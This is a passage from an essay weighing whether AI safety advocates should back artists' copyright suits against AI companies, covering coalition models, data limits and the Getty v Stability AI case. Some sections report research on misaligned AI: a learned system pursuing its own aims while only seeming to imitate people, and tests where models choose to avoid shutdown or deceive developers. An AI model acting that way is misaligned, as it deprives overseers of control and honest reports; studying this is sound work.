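Ellen also thought that safety advocates had gained little from years of friendly relations with the laboratories. He pointed out that animal welfare organisations talk to companies while publicly attacking their failings, and draft binding commitments for them to sign. He kept looking for donors, and *Remmelt's Quick takes* (October 2024) listed the Concept Art Association and the European Guild for AI Regulation among groups worth funding to restrict AI companies, along with Pause AI, which protests and lobbies for a halt to AI development.

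### Coal plants and spoiled views

Ellen modelled the plan on the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation. He wrote that it had kept coal from expanding under the Trump administration by suing one coal plant after another over whatever violations it could find. The campaign began long before Trump. In 2008, when George W. Bush was president, the Los Angeles Times' *Coal at heart of climate battle* reported that the Sierra Club or an ally assigned a lawyer to every new coal plant proposed in the United States. The lawyer might argue about zoning or water use, although the campaigners' real concern was global warming. The Sierra Club's *Killing King Coal* puts the number of proposed plants at more than 180, and The New Republic's *The Coal Warriors* reports that the campaigners claimed 65 victories in three years.

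The industry disputed the campaigners' count of 65, according to The Daily Signal. But its lawyers were by then advising clients to allow for delay in every construction plan, because they regarded litigation as inevitable. That advice is better evidence than the count, since it comes from the side being sued. The later decline of coal is harder to credit to lawsuits. Earthjustice, an environmental group that also litigates, says that utilities have set retirement dates for 266 coal plants since 2010. It mentions residents' objections, but also expensive electricity from old plants and collapsing demand for coal.

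The precedent supports Ellen's point that people can use a law about one thing to obstruct another, and that the delays cost real money. It supports him less on what happens afterwards. A utility that couldn't build a coal plant could burn natural gas, which emits about half as much carbon dioxide, so the climate benefited even though customers still got their electricity. But a developer who loses access to scraped pictures can buy licensed ones and train a similar model. Whether the loss would slow anyone down depends on the quality and price of the licensed pictures, which is why opponents of an alliance think data is the wrong target.

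In the discussion under Ellen's plan, several people objected that the lawsuits did not aim to reduce the risk of extinction. A commenter answered with the example of an environmental group that wants to stop a new coal plant. The site's planning permission is not in order, and furious locals are protesting and suing because the plant will ruin their view. They don't care about carbon emissions and would be satisfied if the company moved the plant to another valley. The commenter thought it would be insane for the environmental group to stay out of the fight for that reason, as the objectors' logic implied. The locals' opposition costs the project money, delays it and damages its reputation. Other sites are hard to find, so the company may give up. Most of the opposition comes from people who would never have joined a climate campaign, and some of them may join later out of solidarity. In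 the same way, a rule that forced AI companies to respect creators' rights might slow all of them at once, and it would be easier to get than a full pause because more people want it.

The story is a good answer to anyone who thinks allies must share ultimate aims. It works because both groups want to stop the plant on that site. The artists wanted to stop an image generator, which few safety advocates feared. The comparison therefore holds only if a win against Stability AI would also bind the developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Ellen had such an effect in mind, since a ruling about scraped pictures could apply equally to scraped text. Alternative data must also be hard to find, as the commenter said of other sites.

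Something similar to the story has since happened with data centres. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) counts over 800 community groups in 49 American states that oppose data centre projects because of water, electricity bills and profits that go elsewhere. By the essay's figures, local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The essay notes that none of these groups is protesting against AI in the abstract, and concludes that useful allies do not have to think the same way. A stalled project may restart or move to another county, so the dollar figures overstate what the groups have prevented. Still, the groups are restricting the computing power that frontier developers need, and hardly any of their members had to hear about extinction first.

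### Futerman's shared battle

Six months before Ellen's plan, in the month of the open letter, Gideon Futerman's *We are fighting a shared battle* (2023) argued that safety and ethics advocates already had the same opponent. Futerman, who came from the debate over solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), said he was no expert on AI governance. He wrote that whatever harm one expects from AI will come from a few companies that can make decisions for everyone else and face very little opposition. If language models are "stochastic parrots", a critics' phrase for programs that recombine text without understanding it, the companies cause harm by putting unreliable systems in charge of things that matter. If the models are close to superintelligence, the companies are risking everyone's life. He thought the right response in both cases was to slow or stop the research,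 reduce the hype and bring the companies under public control.

"Supporting copyright suits" appears in the essay's list of ways to restrain the companies, along with competition law, liability for what a model produces, and control of computing power, but artists are not the essay's main subject. He thought the courts were underused in general. He said that coalitions smaller and poorer than those AI critics could quickly assemble had halted development in his own field for at least a decade, and that others had restricted nuclear energy and, in some regions, genetically modified crops. These cases show that people with different motives can stop a technology together, but each technology had powerful critics and weak demand where it stalled, which was hardly true of AI in 2023.

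The weakness in Futerman's argument is that two groups may blame the same companies and still need different things done about them. A consent rule might even make matters worse by his own standard, how much power the companies hold, if the Electronic Frontier Foundation is right that it would leave the market to the richest developers. Other items on his list, such as competition law, don't have this problem.

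Readers also objected that people in a broad coalition may stop saying what they believe because an ally would find it strange. This could do more harm than usual to a movement that depends on careful reasoning about unfamiliar risks. Someone replied under the essay that the harm is probably real, but that allies also know things the group doesn't, so a coalition may improve the group's thinking on balance. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence either way. In an alliance with artists, the problem looks small, since paying for a lawsuit about copying doesn't oblige anyone to keep quiet about the risk of extinction.

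Activists have since tried protesting as a broad coalition. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a march past AI companies' London offices, where the head of PauseAI Global told the crowd that they had come with different concerns, including safety, labour and art, but had all concluded that AI should slow down.

### Park and Tegmark's model

Ellen and Futerman assumed that the companies' opponents would do better together. In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (October 2023), Peter Park and Max Tegmark tried to work out when that is true. Both were in the physics department of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Tegmark also led the Future of Life Institute, and Park co-founded the campaign group StakeOut.AI. They distinguish current victims of AI, such as artists, from future victims, whose livelihoods it has not yet affected, and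 ask why the future victims give the current ones so little help.

They describe the conflict as a series of battles between a "pro-human movement" in m parts and an "AI replacement movement" in n parts. Each battle is like a one-coin bet between two gamblers who start with m and n coins and play until one is broke. The pro-human movement wins the war once it is n battles ahead and loses once it is m battles behind.

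The total strength of the AI side is s times that of the movement. Each side divides its strength equally among its parts, and the odds in a battle are the ratio between one part's strength and the other's. If the movement's total strength is F, its part has F/m and the opposing part has sF/n. The movement therefore wins a battle with probability 1/(1 + x), where x = sm/n. Its chance of winning the whole war is

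$$q = \frac{1 - x^{m}}{1 - x^{m+n}}, \qquad x = \frac{sm}{n}$$

except when x is exactly 1, where q = m/(m + n). With an AI side in ten parts (n = 10), the formula gives these chances of victory:

| Relative strength of the AI side (s) | One part | Two parts | Three parts | Four parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

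When s is 4, a united movement wins about three times in five, and splitting in two cuts its chance to 0.39. When s is 2, two parts do slightly better than one. Splitting makes each part weaker, but it also gives the movement a reserve. At s = 2, a united movement wins any single battle with probability 0.83, but it loses the war if it loses the first battle. After a split, each part wins a battle with probability only 0.71, but the movement can lose the first battle and recover. At s = 4, the same split lowers the chance in each battle from 0.71 to 0.56, and the reserve doesn't make up for that. The two arrangements are about equally good when s is 2.5.

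Park and Tegmark prove a general version of this. For any large enough s, complete unity gives the best chance, and the chance falls towards zero as the number of parts grows. Their proof also covers battles in which luck matters more or less, or in which the defender or the attacker has an advantage. For the rest of the paper they assume that s is large enough, because AI companies have a lot of money and their models keep improving. That assumption is plausible, but nobody has measured s, and the model implies "we should unite" only under that assumption.

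Some of the model's results also depend on assumptions that have little to do with artists or AI. In the model, a united movement is finished after its first defeat, but a real coalition that loses one lawsuit can usually bring another, so the advantage of having two parts at s = 2 may be an artefact. The united movement does well at s = 4 only because its opponent is divided into ten equal parts that never help one another. If the AI side has five parts, a united movement's chance of winning falls to 0.27 and a two-part movement's to 0.06, so unity is still much better than division, but defeat is likely either way.

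### Who refuses to join

Even when unity gives everyone a better chance, a member may not want to pay for it. Suppose the movement is in m₀ parts and could merge into m₁. Each member would pay a cost c now, and would receive a benefit b in every later period if the movement wins. Members discount the future at a rate r, so that a benefit is worth less to them the later it comes. A member does best to refuse when

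$$\frac{1}{e^{r}-1}\cdot\frac{b}{c}\cdot\bigl(q(m_1)-q(m_0)\bigr) < 1$$

The first factor is the present value of receiving one unit in every future period, and the last is the gain in the chance of victory. With n = 10 and s = 4, merging two parts into one raises that chance by 0.21. If a period is a year and r = 0.05, the first factor is 19.5, so the member should join if the cost is below about 4.2 years' worth of benefit. If r = 0.5, he should join only if the cost is below a third of one year's benefit.

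Park and Tegmark derive five kinds of refusal from this inequality. "Myopic" members have a high r. "Naive" members underestimate what AI will do to them, so they see a small b. "Collaborationists" expect to gain if the AI side wins, which makes b negative, and they refuse even if joining requires no sacrifice. "Defeatists" believe s is so large that unity won't help. At s = 40, even a united movement wins less than once in a million wars. "Complacent" members believe s is so small that the movement will win anyway. Refusal may be sensible, although all these labels imply a mistake. Someone who correctly believes s is 2 has no reason in this model to make sacrifices for a merger that lowers the chance of winning.

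Park and Tegmark give lawyers as an example of future victims who might join the alliance. Alex Champandard, an activist for artists' rights, had publicly begged for a lawyer with experience of a particular kind of copyright claim and said he found few on the artists' side. Park and Tegmark suggest that more lawyers might volunteer if they realised that later models could replace them too. They make a similar argument about the film studios, which were fighting their own writers and actors in 2023 even though, in Park and Tegmark's view, all of them faced the same threat. Some of the studios later sued Midjourney, but over their own films.

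Park and Tegmark support their model with historical examples. The packaging industry founded Keep America Beautiful, a campaign against litter, which split environmentalists into those who wanted to pick up rubbish and those who wanted companies to produce less of it. Napoleon, with 38,000 troops, beat 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrians by separating the two armies. In the Western Desert, a British force of 36,000 defeated a much larger Italian army whose camps were too far apart to help each other. Park and Tegmark chose these cases because they fit the model, and did not look for divided movements that won or united ones that lost. They also quote AI executives whose remarks could encourage each kind of refusal, but concede that the quotations do not prove an intention to divide anyone.

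People who fear extinction should be the easiest to recruit. Their b is very large, and their r is low because they usually insist that the future matters as much as the present. The first two factors are then so large that they should join if backing the artists raises the chance of victory at all. But c must include whatever else the money could have done. One commenter on Ellen's plan thought the current lawsuits were great and hoped they would slow the big companies down, but he would still rather put additional resources into a global moratorium.

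The model also leaves out free riding. Park and Tegmark assume that a merger needs everybody's agreement, so a member who refuses to pay gets no merger. A real donor can refuse to fund the artists and still benefit if others fund them, which makes refusal more tempting than the inequality implies. A willing donor can also act without the others' agreement. For example, one foundation could have paid for Ellen's European case even if every other safety organisation had ignored it.

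### When the allies want different things

Park and Tegmark's most doubtful assumption is that the same outcome would be a victory for every member of the alliance. A commenter told Ellen that many creators might be content with fair royalties, or with a basic income and a share of the profits, and that neither would reduce the risk of extinction. Ellen answered that creators "don't just want to be paid money" and wanted companies to ask for consent. The creators he talked to wanted no large models that reproduced their work, which was close enough to what safety advocates wanted, at least for now.

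He described the artists' demands accurately, but the artists were not demanding a ban. If Stability AI trained a new model only on pictures whose owners had agreed and been paid, Ortiz would have won most of what she asked for, while safety advocates would have another model to worry about. Plaintiffs may also settle for money, as the authors who sued Anthropic did.

To account for this in the inequality, suppose that only one in five of the artists' possible victories would slow AI development. A safety advocate's expected benefit then falls to a fifth, and at r = 0.05 the most he should give up for a merger falls from 4.2 years' worth of benefit to about ten months' worth. If he really expects extinction, the merger is still well worth it, so the argument for an alliance holds even when the two groups' aims differ considerably. It fails if none of the likely victories would slow the models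 he fears.

Losing a lawsuit can also make things worse. One commenter cited Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who in his view had brought weak cases against technology companies and lost them, creating precedents that would restrict the commission in future. If a court holds that training on scraped work is lawful, later plaintiffs have to get around that ruling, and companies that had been nervous about the law can invest with more confidence.

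Ellen agreed, calling this a strong point. He said his project would prepare the European case rigorously instead of filing quickly, as the artists had done in the United States. He thought their first complaint had contained technical errors, especially in its description of the pictures Stable Diffusion produced. Champandard was by then advising the artists. Ellen added that courts in continental Europe do not formally set precedents, but admitted that judges consider each other's decisions.

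The point about preparation is sound, since the artists' rewritten complaint fared much better than their first. The point about precedent is weaker than Ellen made it. A ruling by an American trial judge like Orrick doesn't bind other judges either; only an appeals court's ruling can do that. The text and data mining exception comes from a directive, so a national court in Europe can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to interpret it, and the answer binds courts in every member state. A European suit could therefore win or lose a consent rule for the whole Union, however carefully the lawyers had prepared.

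## The case against an alliance

In *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, Barnett (2022) argued against recruiting the artists to help slow down AI. He published it four days after Grace's essay on slowing down AI, in which she had thanked him. He reported that some of his friends wanted to side with the artists, whatever their reasons, because it might delay AI. He used "neo-luddites" for people who resist a technology to protect jobs, after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. A commenter objected that the word made artists sound like people who fear all technology.

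He felt sorry for artists who would lose income, but he thought nearly free, personalised entertainment would be so valuable that society should not give it up to protect them. His main argument, which is about extinction, does not depend on this view. He agreed with much of Grace's essay and did not mind if a safety advocate told the artists that she also wanted delay, for other reasons. But he objected to treating "better than nothing" as a reason to promote the artists' own policies, and would not support, for example, funding the Concept Art Association's lobbyist.

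### Slowing the right thing

Barnett began with the three inputs to AI progress: computing power, data and algorithms. If a law restricts one of them, developers will carry on with the others, and the resulting AI will be different. A company short of chips has a reason to look for more efficient algorithms, while one short of text may generate its own or let models learn by trial and error. Aligning a system means making it pursue what people intend, and some of these systems may be easier to align. So he wanted differential development, which slows dangerous technology relative to the technology that makes it safe, and he saw no reason to expect a copyright rule to achieve this.

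Barnett also mentioned, as a side point, the danger of an "overhang", in which a restricted input becomes available again after the other inputs have improved. If the courts enforced a consent rule for five years and a higher court then overturned it, developers could immediately train on the whole web using chips and algorithms that had improved for five years. Safety researchers would have little time to study the intermediate systems. An overhang seems less likely if developers buy licences year by year, because they would then regain the data gradually, but a rule that rests on a court ruling can still end suddenly.

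Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, replied that what matters is how much a rule hinders alignment work relative to risky work. By this measure, a delay that affects both equally doesn't help. Suppose powerful AI is ten years away and safety researchers need twelve. If a rule makes both kinds of work take 20% longer, powerful AI arrives after 12 years and the safety work is ready after 14.4, which is still too late. If the rule instead adds 30% to the time needed for powerful AI and only 5% to the time needed for safety work, powerful AI arrives after 13 years and the safety work is ready in time, after 12.6.

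Casper thought a copyright law could easily pass this test. He argued that even a law aimed at image generators would deprive AI companies of revenue, slow research that might later go into more dangerous systems, and set precedents for other kinds of model. He challenged Barnett to give a concrete case where such a law would hurt alignment researchers more than their competitors. He had a point in placing the burden of proof on Barnett, since companies use scraped data mostly to make their models more capable.

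Other readers worried that a rule would bind the wrong developers. One quoted a comment by Rohin Shah, also a safety researcher, that public pressure tends to restrict the companies with safety teams, while companies that dismiss the danger say they are only building tools. Another feared that careful Western projects would fall behind projects abroad. Shah's worry applies less to copyright than to rules about "advanced AI", because infringement doesn't depend on what a company calls its product. Enforcement still requires catching the infringer, however. When a reader suggested that strict data laws might push advanced AI to the margins, as happened with pirated films, Barnett agreed and said he had not thought to include the point in his essay.

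### Artists want something else

The artists did not share Barnett's fear of extinction, so he expected their policies to reduce the risk only by coincidence. Fair royalties might satisfy many creators, as a commenter told Ellen, without making extinction any less likely. Ellen doubted that the companies would ever pay enough, since they compete for profit, lobby governments and avoid tax. If he was right, the artists would have to keep fighting, which would suit safety advocates better than a settlement. But Anthropic's settlement with authors suggests that a company can pay and continue operating.

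A commenter called c.trout thought Barnett had misdescribed the artists, who wanted opt-in, compensation or both, and had not asked for a ban on using copyrighted work. They wanted the same treatment that musicians already had. The makers of Dance Diffusion, a music generator, had been more careful about copyright than the makers of Stable Diffusion, which presumably made their work harder. The commenter could not see how anyone would measure whether the resulting model was any less aligned, and hadn't heard anyone demand an end to scraping ordinary text. This last point was a reasonable description of December 2022, but authors sued over text soon afterwards.

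The correction weakens Barnett's picture of developers confined to very old books, but it doesn't much help the case for an alliance, because a milder rule also slows developers less.

Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends, thought people should judge the likely demands one at a time. He expected artists to ask for no copyright for generated pictures, opt-in for training data, labels on generated content, and pressure on social media sites to show less of it. He thought labels would help safety slightly and had no firm view on the rest. But he noted that opt-in, which was supposed to limit developers' access to data, might backfire by creating an industry to supply it. Hardly anyone sold carefully selected training datasets, because it was hard to stop others from copying them. Stronger copyright would make datasets worth owning, and companies might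 then invest in producing much better ones.

Lauro Langosco, another safety researcher, doubted that safety advocates would simply adopt the artists' programme. He wrote that in a successful alliance, the two groups would look for shared interests and push only for those. A commenter who had organised climate protests suggested taking a sound AI policy to the artists, explaining how it would solve their problem, and working with whoever agreed. The commenter argued that the artists were going to campaign anyway, and that without such conversations they might get a worse law passed.

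This answers the point about coincidence well, since allies can negotiate, but there are limits to what they can agree on. A safety advocate might persuade illustrators to support a cap on computing power as well as opt-in, but she would be unlikely to persuade them to give up opt-in in exchange for the cap. If opt-in turned out to be harmful, she would have helped to pass it. David Manheim, who works on policy, complained that Barnett was discouraging cooperation in general without saying which kinds were bad. Barnett admitted that he had been vague, and changed his title back to one that began with "Slightly". Manheim agreed with him that paying for the association's lobbyist, the one concrete case, would be a poor use of money.

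### Laws that are hard to replace, and the five-year exception

Barnett feared that a poor law would prevent a better one. In a comment on another copy of the essay, he wrote that if public anger about jobs produced the first AI regulator, its officials might care only about employment, and replacing them later would be much harder than appointing the right people at the start. His opponent in that discussion thought a coalition that passed one AI law would find it easier to pass the next. Barnett agreed that this was true of similar laws, but not of a switch to an entirely different system.

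The two also disagreed about whether an arbitrary new rule would probably be an improvement. The opponent put the chance at about 50%, because nobody had designed the existing laws with alignment in mind. Barnett replied that people had adjusted those laws to new risks over thousands of years, so a random change would probably make things worse. The opponent answered that few of those years involved anything like AI. Neither had evidence, and the general question matters less here than the particular law. A consent rule would create owners who earn money from licences, and these owners would defend the rule more stubbornly than any official would. But the rule would not stop a legislature from passing a separate law on computing power. The two would compete for lawmakers' attention, which is a smaller problem than the lock-in Barnett described.

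He made an exception for the case where very powerful AI was less than five years away. There might then be little left to do except join "vaguely friendly groups" and help them pass badly designed regulations, which he called "desperate, but sensible". With more time, he expected better opportunities, because most people naturally care about human extinction and would care more as AI improved.

The five years in Barnett's exception run until December 2027, so nobody can yet say whether it applied when he wrote the essay. Anyone deciding today has to ask how far away powerful AI is now. Models have improved so much since 2022 that someone who then expected it in fifteen years has good reason to expect it sooner. If she gives it a one-in-three chance of arriving within five years, then by Barnett's own reasoning there is a one-in-three chance that an alliance is sensible, and she has to weigh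 that against the harm a bad rule would do if powerful AI takes longer. Lock-in also matters less when time is short, because there is less time to regret the law.

However, the exception is a reason to prefer measures that work quickly, and the artists' main lawsuit is slow. The hearing on fair use in *Andersen* is due in late September 2027, about three months before Barnett's original five years run out, and appeals could follow. Short timelines are a better argument for helping artists with legislation or protests than for funding their lawsuits. They are also an argument for campaigns that mention extinction openly, which had hardly begun when Barnett wrote and now compete for the same money.

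### Data that alignment research might need

Finally, Barnett argued that limits on data could hurt alignment research directly. In 2022, a laboratory could usually get the text it wanted for a safety experiment unless the text was private. Under a strict copyright law, it might not be able to. "If deep learning architectures are marble, data is the sculptor," Barnett wrote, meaning that a network could become any of a huge number of programs and that the training data determines which. A copyright rule would prevent researchers from creating some of those programs for reasons unrelated to safety. Barnett admitted that nobody knew which data would be useful.

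Sevilla doubted that much of the data alignment researchers need was public. He thought they mainly needed scores and direct feedback on what a model had done, which laboratories collect for themselves. Public material such as Amazon reviews might be enough for toy experiments. Langosco thought a ban on learning from users' conversations with a chatbot would be harmful, but that digital artists were not lobbying for one. He thought the obvious effect of a strong data rule was to slow the development of more capable models, and that its effects on alignment were more speculative and probably smaller.

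Barnett's opponent in the other discussion asked why anybody should trust an alignment method that fails without the whole web, which is an arbitrary fraction of all the data that could exist. The opponent argued that if data were scarce, companies might have to develop methods that work in principle, instead of adding more data until a chatbot seems well behaved. Barnett replied that the amount of data matters in practice. He was inclined to think, with low confidence, that losing 98% of the data would not decide whether alignment succeeded. He was sure only that an arbitrary limit was unlikely to help, so the argument depends mostly on whether the limit is arbitrary.

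Limits on training data can work well when developers choose them for their effect on safety. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models whose developers filtered out biology text that could help someone build a weapon. This left the models with little knowledge of the dangerous topics without harming their general abilities. It also made them resistant to further training meant to teach those topics, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (pieces of words). Barnett's point about targeting therefore applies to data, but it does not mean that restricting data is a poor approach in general. Copyright restricts data by owner instead of by danger, so it might keep a watercolour of a fox out of a model's training data but allow a virology paper under a free licence.

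### Kosoy's three thresholds

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, came closest to describing the case Casper had asked for. She thought the algorithms of 2022 lacked some key ingredients of general intelligence but might still produce it by brute force, given enough data and computing power, much as evolution produced humans without being intelligent. The result would be a "mesa-optimizer", a learned system that pursues its own aims, and she expected those aims to be wrong however carefully the developers chose the training goal.

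She defined three amounts of resources. The "mesa-resource-frontier" is what developers need to reach transformative AI by brute force, with something like current algorithms. The "direct-resource-frontier" is what they need if they know the missing algorithms and make no attempt at alignment. The "aligned-resource-frontier" is what they need to build an aligned system. The direct frontier is the lowest of the three. Kosoy guessed, without much confidence, that brute force would cost more than alignment. With invented values of 10 for the direct frontier, 30 for the aligned one and 100 for brute force, a limit on resources has these effects:

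| Limit | What developers can build | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | All three kinds of system | Too lax, because brute force can produce unaligned AI |
| 50 | Aligned AI, or unaligned AI with the missing algorithms | The best range |
| 20 | Only unaligned AI with the missing algorithms | Harmful, because alignment is out of reach |
| 5 | None of them | Gains time |

The same law can therefore help or harm depending on where it sets the limit, and tightening it can turn a good limit into a bad one. The strictest limit gains time, but if a government later relaxes it gradually from 5 to 50, developers will pass through the range from 10 to 30, in which they can build powerful AI but cannot align it. If the guess about the order is wrong, and brute force takes 30 while alignment takes 100, there is no good range, because any limit that allows aligned AI also allows brute force.

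The main uncertainty is how much extra an aligned system would need, and Kosoy gave reasons on both sides. Good theory should improve a system's abilities along with its safety, and an AI clever enough to transform the world should be able to work out what people value, if that is its goal. But safeguards may add to what a system needs. Some proposals make an AI learn more slowly to avoid irreversible mistakes. Others have it simulate human judgement before it acts, a step that an unaligned competitor would skip. An aligned system might also have to avoid efficient methods that nobody fully understands.

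Under a consent rule, nobody would set the limit. It would depend on how many owners agreed and what they charged, and it would loosen as developers signed more licences. Kosoy worried about this kind of gradual relaxation. She also pointed out that data and computing power may have different thresholds. A developer with little data but plenty of chips might get round the rule. Her model is partly reassuring, because she believed that nobody in 2022 had the algorithms that the two lower thresholds assume. Until somebody finds them, any limit below the brute-force threshold only causes delay. That reassurance depends on her belief that brute force would need so many resources, which looks less safe given the progress of brute force since then.

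### Do models learn human values from everyone's data?

Quintin Pope, also an alignment researcher, gave a more specific reason to fear data limits. He thought the best hopes for alignment began with imitation. A language model learns to behave like a person by predicting what people wrote, and this is the main way current models acquire human values. If a law excluded much human writing from training, models would imitate people less reliably and might miss the subtler parts of what people care about. He also thought such a law might be unfair, because people whose work it excluded would have no influence on the values of the first transformative AI.

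The fairness argument is weaker under opt-in than under a ban, because someone who refuses has made a choice. But an owner's refusal can exclude a writer who would have agreed, and people who seldom write online have little influence on the data either way. Kosoy's comment contains a deeper objection to Pope's hope. A mesa-optimizer trained to imitate people may do so only while that serves its own aims, so adding more human writing wouldn't make it safe.

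When Pope wrote, there was little direct evidence about how pretraining data affects a model's values. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers then teach it to act as an assistant, partly with a reward model, a second model that scores its answers in place of a human judge. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models. Those built on Meta's Llama models favoured words related to "agency", roughly ambition and competence, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured "communion", roughly warmth and connection to others. The difference remained when the team trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data, and they traced it to the pretrained models. This supports the first half of Pope's claim, that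 a good deal of a model's values comes from pretraining. It doesn't show that broader data gives better values, and Llama and Gemma differ in more than their data.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied the training data in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four language models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each. One model received ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed sinister non-human minds, about 9% of the collection, and repeated other documents to replace them. The other two received the ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices, behaving badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving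 the developers. They based the extra documents on one set of scenarios, drawn from articles, and kept a second set, drawn from textbooks, separate to test whether the effect would carry over to it.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
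| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Part of the difference survived post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the article scenarios, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary model after post-training, which a simple theory of imitation would not predict.

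A model that guessed at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may reflect weak understanding more than bad values. Tice and colleagues used small models and single questions, trained each version once, and left out much of the post-training that leading companies use. The most interesting result for the dispute about consent is that these documents made the difference at about 1% of the training data. Most of the benefit remained when the team added only 500 million tokens of them at the very end of pretraining. A developer can have programs write such documents without asking any artist. That supports Sevilla and Langosco against Pope, although those programs were themselves trained on the open web.

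Removing text did no harm in that experiment, but in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a case in which leaving out unpleasant text made a model harder to correct. They trained small language models on clean web text mixed with posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, which made up between none and a quarter of the total. Before any treatment, a model trained with 10% 4chan data averaged 50 out of 100 on a test of toxic output, compared with 41 for the clean model. The researchers then shifted the models' internal activity away from toxicity as they wrote. A mild version of this technique brought the clean model down to 36 and the 4chan model down to 16, with almost no loss in its ability to predict ordinary text. After preference training, a common kind of post-training, the scores were 39 and 27.

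Li and colleagues think that a model trained on plenty of abusive text forms a clearer internal representation of abuse, which developers can then suppress. The advantage began to shrink when such text made up more than 10% of the training data. The result is the best experimental support for Barnett's warning that nobody can tell in advance which data will help with alignment, since most developers would have thrown this data away. It gives less support to Pope, because the improvement came from a particular kind of bad example rather than a wider range of human values.

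### A model from 1930

Barnett had guessed that an AI trained only on public-domain work might feel like a person from more than 95 years ago. In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented such a model in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They chose that date because American copyright has expired on everything older, and Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, noted that the base model's training data is entirely out of copyright. They also trained a second model on modern web text, with the same design and the same amount of computation. The pre-1931 model did worse on standard tests, but about half of the gap disappeared when they removed questions that made no sense in 1930, and it came close to the modern model in understanding language and handling numbers.

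Talkie's makers warn that it reflects the culture and values of its sources and may offend users. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) tested how people reacted to those values. The researchers took moral questions from old opinion surveys, such as whether a married woman should take a paid job if her husband can support her, and recorded how talkie and GPT-5.5, a current OpenAI model, judged each one. Then 240 people in Britain and the United States talked to one of the two models and tried to predict its judgments. Before the conversation, both groups thought people a hundred years ago had cared more about being kind and honest than people do today. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to talkie, the 1930 model, lowered their rating of the past from 5.49 to 4.66, while those who talked to GPT-5.5 lowered it only from 5.54 to 5.39.

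The participants evidently found the old model's moral views less attractive than they had expected for its period. This is only indirect evidence for Pope, because the team measured people's opinions of the past and did not test whether either model was safe. The team also acknowledges that the two models differ in style and ability as well as in the age of their data. Nor is Talkie purely a product of 1930, since its makers used modern Claude models in post-training and some later text slipped into its data. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) note in *A Language Model from 1913* that Talkie could name the American president of 1936. They built their own model from more strictly filtered text published up to 1913. They made its training answers out of words from the old documents because they expected modern examples to introduce modern attitudes.

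The artists asked for an opt-in system, which would still let developers train on recent work whose owners agreed, and on material that companies commission or generate themselves. Pope would be right to worry if data restrictions left developers with only old books, since post-training with modern help did not turn talkie into a modern moral adviser. But none of these experiments used the kind of collection that opt-in would leave, and the values a model learned from it would depend largely on which owners agreed.

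## Could the courts have imposed a consent rule?

A court may find that training on copyrighted works is lawful, which lets the developer carry on. If it finds the training unlawful, it may make the developer pay or order it to stop using the works. Only an order to stop lets an owner refuse whatever the developer offers. Ellen and others who hoped that the artists' suits would slow AI down needed such orders, or at least damages so high that companies would rather ask permission first. They also needed rulings that affected more developers than the one in court. By mid-November 2026, judges in Britain, Germany, India and the United States had decided parts of the question, mostly in suits over text.

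### Getty's claims in London

Getty Images was better placed to win than any illustrator. It licenses pictures in more than 200 countries and keeps detailed records of them, and it accused Stability AI of scraping 12 million of them, as Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images* reported. Getty sued in London in 2023, and the suit came to include six claims.

| Claim | What Getty accused Stability AI of | Result |
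|---|---|---|
| Training | Copying Getty's pictures to train Stable Diffusion | Abandoned at trial |
| Outputs | Offering a model that generated copies of Getty's pictures | Abandoned at trial |
| Database right | Taking material from Getty's database of captioned pictures | Abandoned with the two claims above |
| Secondary infringement | Bringing an infringing copy, the model itself, into the United Kingdom and distributing it | Dismissed, with permission to appeal |
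| Trade marks | Generating pictures that carried Getty's and iStock's watermarks | Succeeded in a few instances |
| Passing off | Misleading the public with those watermarks | Not decided |

Only the training claim could have produced a consent rule. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Stability AI did not deny copying Getty's pictures, but it denied copying them in the United Kingdom, and British copyright law covers only copying done there. Getty pointed out that some of the company's staff and contractors worked in Britain, so some of the copying might have taken place there. But the training had been complicated, and Stability AI had kept few records of it. At the trial in June 2025, the company's witnesses testified that all the training had run on cloud servers abroad and that nobody had needed to download the datasets to a British computer. Mondaq also blames Getty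 for rushing to trial and not properly following up leads in the documents Stability AI had disclosed, which left Getty unable to ask the judge to draw conclusions from the gaps.

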